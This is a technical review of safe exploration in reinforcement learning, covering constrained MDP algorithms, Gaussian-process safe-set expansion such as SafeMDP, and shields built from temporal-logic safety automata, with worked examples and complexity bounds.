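If the confidence intervals hold, the raised cost of a policy is never below its true cost, so any policy that passes the last step is safe. The intervals hold simultaneously in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ in advance.

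Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found this algorithm too cautious in practice. Their algorithm, *DOPE*, also raises the cost estimates, but its linear program chooses both the policy and the most favourable transition probabilities within the confidence intervals. This second source of optimism encourages exploration. The policy remains safe because the cost penalty covers the largest possible gap between the chosen probabilities and the true ones. DOPE also uses narrower intervals for transitions that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, and follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes at the start instead of testing the baseline in each episode.

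### Regret and the length of the baseline phase

The price of this caution is lost reward, measured by the regret

R(K) = Σ [ J(π*) − J(π_k) ],

where π* is the best policy within the limit, π_k is the policy in episode k, and the sum runs over all K episodes. An agent that never leaves a mediocre baseline has a regret proportional to K. If the regret grows only as √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

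The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with the number of episodes. A is the number of actions and T is the total number of steps. All the guarantees hold with high probability.

| Algorithm | Required knowledge | Regret | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | Transition probabilities and a safe baseline | T^(3/4) | None |
| OptPess-LP | A safe baseline | H³ · √(S³AK) / (d − c₀) | None |
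| DOPE | A safe baseline | H³ · S · √(AK) / (d − c₀) | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | That some policy has cost c₀ < d | H³ · √(S³AK) / (d − c₀) | Bounded in total |

DOPE's regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S, which is 10 for a model with 100 states. Halving the safety margin d − c₀ doubles both bounds, and doubling the horizon at the same margin multiplies them by eight.

The margin also determines how long the agent has to follow the baseline. For DOPE, the number of episodes is proportional to

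S² · A · H⁴ / (d − c₀)²,

so half the margin means four times as many episodes. For OptPess-LP, the number grows with S³ instead of S².

### The problems tested

Bura and colleagues tested both algorithms on three small simulated problems. In one, a wireless base station streams media to a device whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses a fast or a slow service. It should keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times on average. Another problem is a ring of three states with six-step episodes. In the third, a shop that can store six items plans its purchases for a week.

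Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit, whereas an earlier optimistic algorithm without the pessimistic cost estimates did so repeatedly. OptPess-LP followed the baseline for so long that its regret stayed high in all three problems. For the streaming problem, which has 21 states and two actions, the formulas suggest a baseline phase of about 550,000 episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP, ignoring constants and logarithms. This assumes that the baseline uses the fast service once per episode on average.

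These tests provide little evidence about physical danger, because the three limits are on waiting, use of the fast service, and spending on stock. Bura and colleagues warn that a policy within its expected limit may still enter harmful states on a small fraction of runs. In a power system, this could trip the breakers.

Computation is another obstacle. DOPE's linear program has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step, or 8,820 in the streaming problem. A warehouse grid of 10,000 cells with four moves and 50-step episodes would need 20 billion variables, and the algorithm solves a new program before every episode. Most of these variables could be removed if it were known in advance that a robot can only reach neighbouring cells. Bura and colleagues leave larger problems, in which a learned function replaces the table of states, to future work.

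### A barrier in front of the limit

Policy-gradient methods avoid listing the states by adjusting the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analyse a policy-gradient method that keeps every policy within the limit with high probability. With a single limit, it maximises

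J(π) + η · log(d − J_c(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit, so it acts as a barrier. In the gradient, the cost has a weight of η/(d − J_c(π)), which plays the role of a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, this weight rises before the policy breaks the limit.

With η = 0.1, the two-route robot reaches the maximum by taking the short route with probability 0.419. It earns 7.68 instead of the optimal 7.78, and its crash probability is 0.00225 below the limit. The weight at this point is 0.1/0.00225 ≈ 44.4, the same as the Lagrange multiplier, but the barrier method gives a mix of the two routes because its weight changes with the policy. The lost reward equals η here, so a smaller η brings the robot closer to the optimum but also closer to the limit.

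A barrier alone does not keep the agent safe, because a large step can jump over it. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore restrict the length of each step in parameter space to at most

α / (√(M·α) + 2b),

where α is a cautious estimate of the remaining distance to the limit, b is a cautious estimate of how fast the cost changes along the step, and M bounds the curvature. A step of length x can raise the cost by at most b·x + M·x²/2, and under this rule the increase is never more than half of α. With M = 1, b = 0.1 and α = 0.04, for example, the step has a length of at most 0.1 and uses up at most 0.015. A further cap shortens steps where the slope of the barrier changes quickly.

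Near the limit, the agent needs very accurate estimates. The number of runs needed to estimate the gradient to a given accuracy grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance requires 16 times as many runs. If the policy class is rich enough, the method needs a total number of samples proportional to ε⁻⁶ to come within roughly ε of the best reward. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with ε⁻⁴ for a leading policy-gradient method that only keeps the average violation at zero. Their full bound for a single limit also contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10⁴⁴ for γ = 0.99. The bound proves that the method converges, but it is too large to help plan an experiment.

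The proof also assumes that the policy keeps exploring. Ni and Kamgarpour show that common policies for discrete actions violate this assumption as they become deterministic. With one cost limit, however, an optimal policy can be almost entirely deterministic. Restricting the policy's parameters restores the assumption but can exclude the exact optimum. In their simulated gridworld experiment, the method stayed safe without manual tuning of the step size, while two competing methods needed such tuning to stay safe.

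### Slater's condition and the price of a small margin

Slater's condition requires at least one policy with an expected cost strictly below the limit. The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable expected cost. For the two-route robot, it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. No baseline's margin d − c₀ can exceed ζ.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determined how much a small ζ adds to the cost of learning. Their learner has a simulator from which it can sample the outcome of any action in any state, and it must return a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum. If the policy may also exceed the limit by ε, the learner needs about

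S·A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

samples, as many as for a problem with no constraint. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, this rises to

S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε² · ζ²).

The extra factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) comes from the safety buffer. To allow for errors in its estimates, the learner aims for a limit stricter by Δ. It can meet this limit by mixing the safest policy into the optimal one with probability Δ/ζ. Since total reward can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), mixing can lose up to Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)) in reward. To keep the loss within ε, Δ must be at most εζ(1 − γ), and estimating the cost to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ². With γ = 0.99, the strict requirement multiplies the number of samples by 10,000 if ζ = 1, and by a million if ζ = 0.1.

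Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee a strictly safe, near-optimal policy with fewer samples in the worst case. Later work has therefore extended the result to other settings without removing the dependence on ζ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that an agent learning from its own episodes, without a simulator, needs about S·A·H³/ε² samples if small violations are acceptable and S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. In the streaming problem, the agent can avoid the fast service altogether, so ζ equals the limit of 5, and ruling out violations quadruples the number of samples. With a limit of 0.5, ruling out violations would multiply the number by 400.

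*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/(ε²ζ²) growth for agents judged by their long-run average reward. The algorithms generally require the value of ζ, which is hard to estimate in practice. According to *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), any positive lower bound on ζ is enough, but a looser bound requires more samples.

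The strict requirement in these results applies only to the final policy, not to the policies followed during learning. Staying safe throughout may be even harder, and Ni and Kamgarpour list lower bounds for that problem as an open question.

### Learning without a safe starting policy

An agent without a baseline cannot guarantee safety from the first episode, because it has no data to tell harmless actions from harmful ones. Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for an agent that knows only that some policy has an expected cost c₀ below the limit d. The algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time. Early episodes may break the limit, but the total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of episodes.

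This guarantee is weakened by the same cancellation problem as the older regret bounds for Lagrangian methods. The bound is also very large for the streaming problem with c₀ = 1, where its leading term is about 58 million excess uses of the fast service, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode can exceed the limit by at most five uses, so the bound would allow more than 11 million episodes with the maximum violation.

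A real system therefore needs a baseline from some other source, such as an existing controller with a good safety record. Zheng and Ratliff leave the general problem of finding one to future work. Bura and colleagues obtained theirs by solving the true model under a stricter limit, which an agent in an unknown environment cannot do.

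## Exploring outward from states known to be safe

Algorithms that start from a safe baseline policy limit only the expected cost, so a single run may still end in a crash. A stricter approach limits what may happen at every step. The agent starts in a small set of safe states, such as the flat ground around a landing site. It enters a new state only when its data show that the state is safe and that there is a way back.

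### Safety as the ability to return

Most exploration algorithms send the agent to states it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly home after a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore define safety as the ability to return. They suppose that an operator recalls the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if the agent can then get back to its home state with probability at least δ by switching to a return policy.

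The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so this probability is an average over all the models it considers possible, and the agent needs one return policy for all of them. Suppose a rover can drive into a valley with two exits, one of which ends in a sand trap, and it does not know which. The other exit is safe, but the rover has only a 0.5 probability of choosing it, so the valley is not safe at δ = 0.98.

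Restricting the agent to δ-safe policies is NP-hard, because even checking whether a single policy is δ-safe can be NP-hard. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The agent leaves home, moves to a far point and waits there. To return, it must pass through every clause in turn. Each clause has three locations, one per term, and the agent can leave a location only if that term is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when an assignment satisfies every clause. A fast test of whether this policy is δ-safe, for a small enough δ, would therefore also solve 3SAT. This difficulty comes from not knowing the model, whereas the hardness results for deterministic policies and strict budgets concern fully known models.

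Planning with the average transition probabilities can make an unsafe action look safe. Suppose the rover can drive down a ledge, with an estimated probability of 0.8 that it could climb back up. The ground does not change, so if the first attempt fails, all later ones will too. In the averaged model, however, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying always gets back. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation, a rover that planned this way did as badly as one with no safety constraint.

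They keep the averaged model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of return. For a move that is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For the ledge, this is 0.32, and the averaged model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the lower bound is 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the descent meets a safety level of 0.7 even though the lower bound falls short of it. The restriction is safe but may exclude good policies.

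The agent now plans in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP for the return policy with the highest lower bound from each state. It then uses a linear program over occupancy measures to solve a CMDP for the best exploration policy whose lower bound is at least δ. It repeats both steps after every move, because each observation changes its beliefs.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into a grid of 50 by 100 squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much each version reduced uncertainty about the height map, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

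| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. Planning all 15,000 steps takes about 45 hours at 10.9 seconds per step.

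### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoids solving a linear program at every step by determining separately which states are safe and which the agent can reach and leave. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the state each action leads to, but not the safety function g, which assigns each state a number that must be at least h. For a rover, g could be the negative of the slope. The agent can take noisy measurements of g in the states it visits.

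To predict g elsewhere, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel k(s, s') specifies the covariance between the values at two states, which is normally higher for states that are closer together. If the prior mean is 0, the prediction after t measurements y has the mean and variance

μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

v(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(s),

where k(s) lists the covariances between s and the measured states, K is the t × t matrix of covariances among the measured states, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the noise variance.

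Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the agent measures a value of 2. For a nearby state whose covariance with the measured state is 0.9, the prediction is 1.78 with a standard deviation of 0.44. For a more distant state with covariance 0.5, it is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction and requires the result to be above 0, the nearby state passes at 0.89 and the distant one fails at −0.74.

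In each round, SafeMDP does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for g at every state, μ(s) ± √(β · v(s)), and intersects it with all earlier intervals. This gives a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s).
2. It certifies a state s if l(s') − L · d(s, s') ≥ h for some state s' in the current safe set. Here d is the distance between the states, and the Lipschitz constant L is the fastest rate at which g can change with distance.
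3. It adds a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one step from the set and can return to the set through certified states.
4. It looks for "expanders", which are safe states where a favourable measurement, equal to u(s), would certify a new state.
5. It sends the agent to the most uncertain expander by the shortest path inside the safe set, and the agent takes a measurement there.

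Exploration ends when there are no expanders left or when the uncertainty at all of them is below a chosen tolerance.

### A small example

Suppose an agent lives on a row of cells numbered 0 to 6 and can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Cell 0 is known to be safe, the threshold is 0, and g changes by at most L = 1 from one cell to the next. For simplicity, assume that measuring a cell narrows that cell's interval to 0.3 on either side of the true value and leaves the other cells' intervals unchanged.

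| Cell | True value of g | Interval after measurement | Furthest cell it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 to 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Never visited | – |
| 6 | −0.6 | Never visited | – |

The lower bound of 2.2 at cell 0 certifies cells 1 and 2 as safe, and they join the safe set one after the other. A Gaussian process is usually least certain far from past measurements, so the agent goes to cell 2 next, then to cells 3 and 4.

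The lower bound at cell 4 is only 0.6, which is too low to certify cell 5 because g might drop by 1 between the two cells. A value as high as the upper bound, 1.2, would be enough, so cell 4 is still an expander and the agent keeps measuring there. Exploration ends once the upper bound falls below 1, even though cell 5 is safe, because no number of measurements at cell 4 can prove it.

Now suppose there is a ledge between cells 3 and 4 that the agent can descend but not climb. Cell 4 still meets the threshold, but the agent could not return from it, so exploration ends at cell 3.

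### Guarantee and Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also certified as safe every state that any algorithm could certify from the same starting set with the same measurement accuracy.

The proof requires very wide confidence intervals, with β = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ), where B bounds the complexity of g, γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide, and δ is now the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05 and t = 100, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations to either side even if γ_t is only 1, so an agent that relied on it would hardly move.

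In their Mars simulation, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives a confidence bound of about 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that, like Moldovan and Abbeel, they aimed for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also tuned the Gaussian process to make the rover both safe and effective on this terrain, and did not use the Lipschitz constant to certify states. The experiment therefore tests the idea behind the algorithm but not the theorem.

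The rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares, next to a crater it could enter but not leave. It could climb at most 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25 degrees. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early, and versions that explored at random or ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe climb. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

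### What the assumptions rule out

SafeMDP requires known, deterministic transitions. This suits a slow rover on firm ground, but not one that may slide sideways on loose sand. Turchetta and colleagues move some of the uncertainty into the safety function. They assume that every move succeeds and treat a climb that might fail as possibly unsafe. This approach cannot represent an action with several possible outcomes.

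The safety function must also be smooth, and the agent must know how smooth. In the row of cells, an overly cautious L of 2.6 would keep the agent at cell 0 for ever, because even the exact value there, 2.5, would be too low to certify a neighbour. With an L of 0.2, the first measurement would certify the whole row, including the unsafe cell 6. Slopes, temperatures and radiation levels usually change gradually, but the method cannot extrapolate across a minefield, where one safe step is no evidence that the next is safe.

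Finally, the agent needs a safe seed, a set of states known to be safe, and must be able to move between any two of them without leaving the set. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there, as a parked rover can. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its seed would have to be something like a complete holding pattern.

SafeMDP maps the safe region but does not optimize reward there. SNO-MDP, which Wachi and Sui (2020) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, first expands the safe region, then learns the reward function and finds a near-optimal policy inside the region. A variant saves time by stopping the expansion when the best policy already leads into the interior of the region. SNO-MDP keeps SafeMDP's three assumptions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) allows a state's safety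 to change over time by using a Gaussian process over both space and time.

### The cost of Gaussian processes

Exact Gaussian-process inference requires inverting or factorising the t × t matrix K + τ²I, which takes a number of operations proportional to t³. At t = 525, the number of iterations in the SafeMDP test, this is about 145 million operations, or under a second at a billion operations per second. At 100,000 measurements it is 10¹⁵ operations, or more than eleven days at the same rate, and the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes. Updating an earlier factorisation takes fewer operations than starting again, but the number per update still grows with the square of t.

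*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler estimate, the weighted average of all measurements within a distance λ. The algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores three running sums for each cell. A new measurement changes only the sums of nearby cells, so the time per update stays constant as measurements accumulate. The algorithm otherwise closely follows SNO-MDP and also requires known deterministic transitions and a safe seed.

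The simpler estimate is biased because nearby cells have slightly different values, so its confidence interval always extends at least L · λ to either side. With the settings for the 20 × 20 test grid, it extends about 0.33 to either side after one nearby measurement, 0.10 after a hundred, and never less than 0.08. For γ = 0.99, the resulting guarantee does not rule out the final policy earning 16 less than the best safe one. This gap is substantial, since no policy can earn more than 100 in total if the reward is at most 1 per step.

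On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 cells, CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds with no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations, which matters on a real rover, where driving takes far longer than computing. Their claim to certify nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP is unreliable because their figure of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells in the grid.

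### An impossibility result for random transitions

If transitions are random, an action is safe only if every state it may lead to is safe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies this case with a limit that must hold at every step. They assume the agent knows in advance which states can follow each action, though not how likely each one is. Without this knowledge, they argue, no safe algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes).

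They consider the two mistakes an agent can make. If it wrongly believes that an action may lead to an unsafe state, it never tries the action, and loses reward in every episode if the action is optimal. If it overlooks an unsafe state that an action can lead to, it will eventually end up in that state.

For example, suppose an agent is in one of two possible worlds. In both, it can press a button or leave it alone, and leaving it alone earns nothing. Pressing the button earns 1 in one world and causes an explosion in the other. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses the button. If the agent must be safe with probability 0.99 in the explosive world, its probability of ever pressing the button there can be at most 0.01. It behaves the same way in the harmless world until its first press, so with probability at least 0.99 it never earns anything there. Its expected regret in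 the harmless world is therefore at least 990 over 1,000 episodes, and it grows in proportion to the number of episodes. More computing power would not help, because the agent can only tell the worlds apart by pressing the button.

Shi and colleagues assume that the possible successor states are known and give an algorithm that works backwards from the last step of an episode. It permits an action only if every possible transition is estimated to meet the limit and leads to a state that is safe at the next step. Bonuses for uncertain transitions encourage the agent to explore within these bounds. The regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and with high probability the agent never breaks the limit.

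The algorithm still needs a safe seed, here a known policy together with all the states it may visit. It also assumes that safety values and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. A small safety margin necessarily adds to the regret, because the lower bound on regret includes a term proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the seed's margin after allowing for differences between possible successors.

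### From grids to unknown dynamics and camera images

Listing every state is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles or camera input. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) instead keeps a set of safe policies and uses a Gaussian process to learn how the system moves. It constrains the expected total cost of an episode, so unlike SafeMDP's guarantee, its guarantee allows individual episodes to exceed the limit.

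ActSafe starts from at least one policy known to be safe. For any other policy, it computes the highest expected cost across all models of the dynamics that fit the data, and treats the policy as safe only if this cost is within the limit. In the first phase, the agent ignores the reward and follows the safe policy expected to visit the most uncertain parts of the model. As the model improves, more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward within this larger set of safe policies.

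This first phase matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial set, and an agent that only maximizes reward has no incentive to collect the data needed to prove that policy safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy followed in training is safe and a finite number of episodes is enough to find a near-optimal policy among those reachable from the seed. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and a known bound on the dynamics' complexity. The number of episodes they prove sufficient includes the factor T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length and ε is the permitted loss of reward, so doubling the episode length multiplies this number by at least 64.

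As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement for continuous systems. They tested it with a simplified safe set and a Gaussian process on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It incurred no cost during learning, while a version that ignored model uncertainty incurred some. The caution also lowered the final reward on the pendulum task.

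For camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. The proof no longer applies, because the networks can all make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the agent detects no danger. The networks also start with random weights, which contain no information about safety, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues describe this as a supervised warm-up and note that it makes up less than 5 per cent of all the data. For a robot that acts ten times a second, it would still take about five and a half hours.

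After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than CPO, LAMBDA and a third method on camera-based Safety Gym tasks. It did not eliminate violations, and it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In separate tests that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version of itself that pursued reward from the start, and it violated the constraint once in one of the tasks.

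Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that ActSafe's guarantee concerns only the final policy's reward, so the agent may perform poorly throughout exploration. They also criticise MASE, a 2023 algorithm by Wachi and co-authors, for requiring an emergency stop that works in any state. Their algorithm, SOOPER, falls back on a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or from earlier data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 5 but not one with 7.

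SOOPER's proof covers both safety and the reward lost during learning. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER achieved better safety and reward than competing methods on standard benchmarks, and they also tested it on a physical system. The proof requires that, with high probability, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's from every state, including states that only the new policy would visit. It also requires the model's error bounds to contain the true dynamics. The experiments use neural networks, whose error bounds can be calibrated on data but not proved correct.

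## Shields that block every action that could lead to harm

Exploring outward from a safe seed is slow because the agent has to collect data before it may enter new states. If engineers already know what each action can lead to, they can compute the safe actions before learning starts. A shield then blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions during and after training. The classical shield, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), blocks any action that could lead to a state where the agent can no longer rule out harm, however unlikely that state is.

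### From a safety rule to an automaton

Computing a shield requires a formal safety rule and a model. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". X p means that p holds at the next step, and G p means that p holds at every step from now on. Suppose a robot overheats if it spends two consecutive steps in hot cells. The rule against this is

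G(hot → X not hot),

or in words, "at every step, if the robot is in a hot cell, it is not in one at the next step".

The classical method handles only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always becomes evident after finitely many steps. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually reaches its target" is not, because a drone that is still flying may yet arrive.

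An algorithm then translates the rule into a safety automaton, a small state machine that reads what happens at each step and stores just enough information to detect a violation. The automaton for the heat rule has three states: "cool", "hot" and "violated". It switches to "hot" when the robot enters a hot cell and back to "cool" if the next cell is not hot. If the next cell is also hot, it switches to "violated" and stays there.

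### The model and the safety game

The shield's model lists the possible outcomes of each action. It needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the safety rule. In one of the original experiments, a simulated car must not hit a wall, and the shield's only input is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away.

Suppose the robot is on a row of six cells and can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Cells 1, 5 and 6 are hot. Cell 4 is an icy slope, where the robot may slide to cell 6 whichever action it takes. Combining this model with the automaton gives states that record the robot's cell and its recent exposure to heat. Only seven of these states matter here: one for each cell when no violation has occurred, and one for all violations.

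The algorithm treats these states as positions in a game between the robot and the environment. The robot chooses an action, the environment chooses any outcome that the model allows, and the robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm works backwards from the violations and marks a state as dangerous if every action there has at least one outcome that is a violation or an already marked state.

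| Round | Newly dangerous | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 6 | Staying and moving left both keep the robot in the heat |
| 2 | Cell 4 | Every action may end in a slide to cell 6 |
| 3 | Cell 5 | Staying or moving right breaks the rule, and moving left leads to cell 4 |
| 4 | None | The robot can stay in cells 2 and 3, and can leave cell 1 for cell 2 |

The remaining cells, 1 to 3, form the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can obey the rule forever. The shield allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in this region. In cell 1 the robot must move right, in cell 2 it may do anything, and in cell 3 it may stay or move left. The shield blocks the move from cell 3 to cell 4 even though cell 4 is cool and the earliest possible violation comes two steps later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before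 the edge.

A worked example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game solved to compute the shield has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow would add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, which is enough to last through three seconds of outflow.

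The time this backward search takes is proportional to the size of the game, which can itself become enormous in a detailed model.

### Why checking one step is enough

The classical shield guarantees safety and minimal interference. Safety means that the shielded agent never breaks the rule, whatever policy it follows. Minimal interference means that the shield never changes the behaviour of a policy that is already safe.

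Both follow from how the algorithm constructs the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one action whose outcomes all stay inside, so an agent that starts there always has an allowed action and never leaves. A blocked action has at least one outcome outside the region, where the agent can no longer rule out a violation. If each outcome in the model has a positive probability, any policy that takes a blocked action has a positive risk of violation, so the shield doesn't restrict any safe policy.

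The shield therefore needs to check only the current state and the possible next states. It can ignore the risks the agent took earlier or might have taken elsewhere, because a zero limit must hold on every possible path separately. This is not true of positive limits, where lower risk on one path can offset higher risk on another.

Heck and colleagues restate the two guarantees for MDPs, where the winning region is the set of states whose minimal risk V_min is zero. The exact probabilities do not affect the shield, which is the same whether the robot slides down the ice half the time or once in a million steps. To build a classical shield, engineers therefore need to know only which states can follow each action. Shi and colleagues had to assume the same knowledge for safe exploration with random transitions.

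### What happens when the model is wrong

Both guarantees are relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimal interference by showing that every blocked action could cause a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The real environment may be safer. If the ice in cell 4 has melted but the model still includes it, the shield keeps blocking a harmless move.

Leaving out a real danger is worse. If cell 3 is icy too and the model omits this, the shield lets the robot stay there, and the robot may slide to cell 6 and overheat. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the game counts any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent. Once such behaviour occurs, the shield no longer guarantees anything.

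A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, *Communications of the ACM*, November 2025).

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both keep the robot in cells 1 to 3, but they affect learning differently.

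With a pre-shield, the agent never tries an unsafe action and does not have to learn to avoid it. The learning algorithm in effect works on an MDP with fewer actions, but it must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, have versions that accept one, while others can be hard to adapt.

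A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. During training, though, it can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose the robot in cell 3 chooses to move right and the shield makes it stay. If the learner credits the reward for staying to "right", the robot may keep choosing "right" indefinitely. This does no harm while the shield is active, but if the shield were removed, the robot would step onto the ice.

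The learner can instead record a penalty for "right", which discourages the action even though the robot has never carried it out. The final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training under both schemes. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several options for replacing a blocked action: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the list has three actions and all are unsafe, the shield chooses a fourth, and the agent can learn from all four in a single step.

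Neither type of shield prevents a learning algorithm from converging. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one. This requires the shield's rules to stay fixed during learning and the agent to observe the states of both the shield and the environment. For the heat rule, the agent only needs to observe the cell number. If the rule allowed two consecutive hot steps but not three, the agent would also need to know how many consecutive hot steps it had just taken.

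### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on an ordinary desktop computer. The table lists their five tasks.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Never hit a wall or spend more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Never hit a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | Never hit a wall | 2 s |
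| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | – |
| Water tank | Keep the level within bounds and each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 s |

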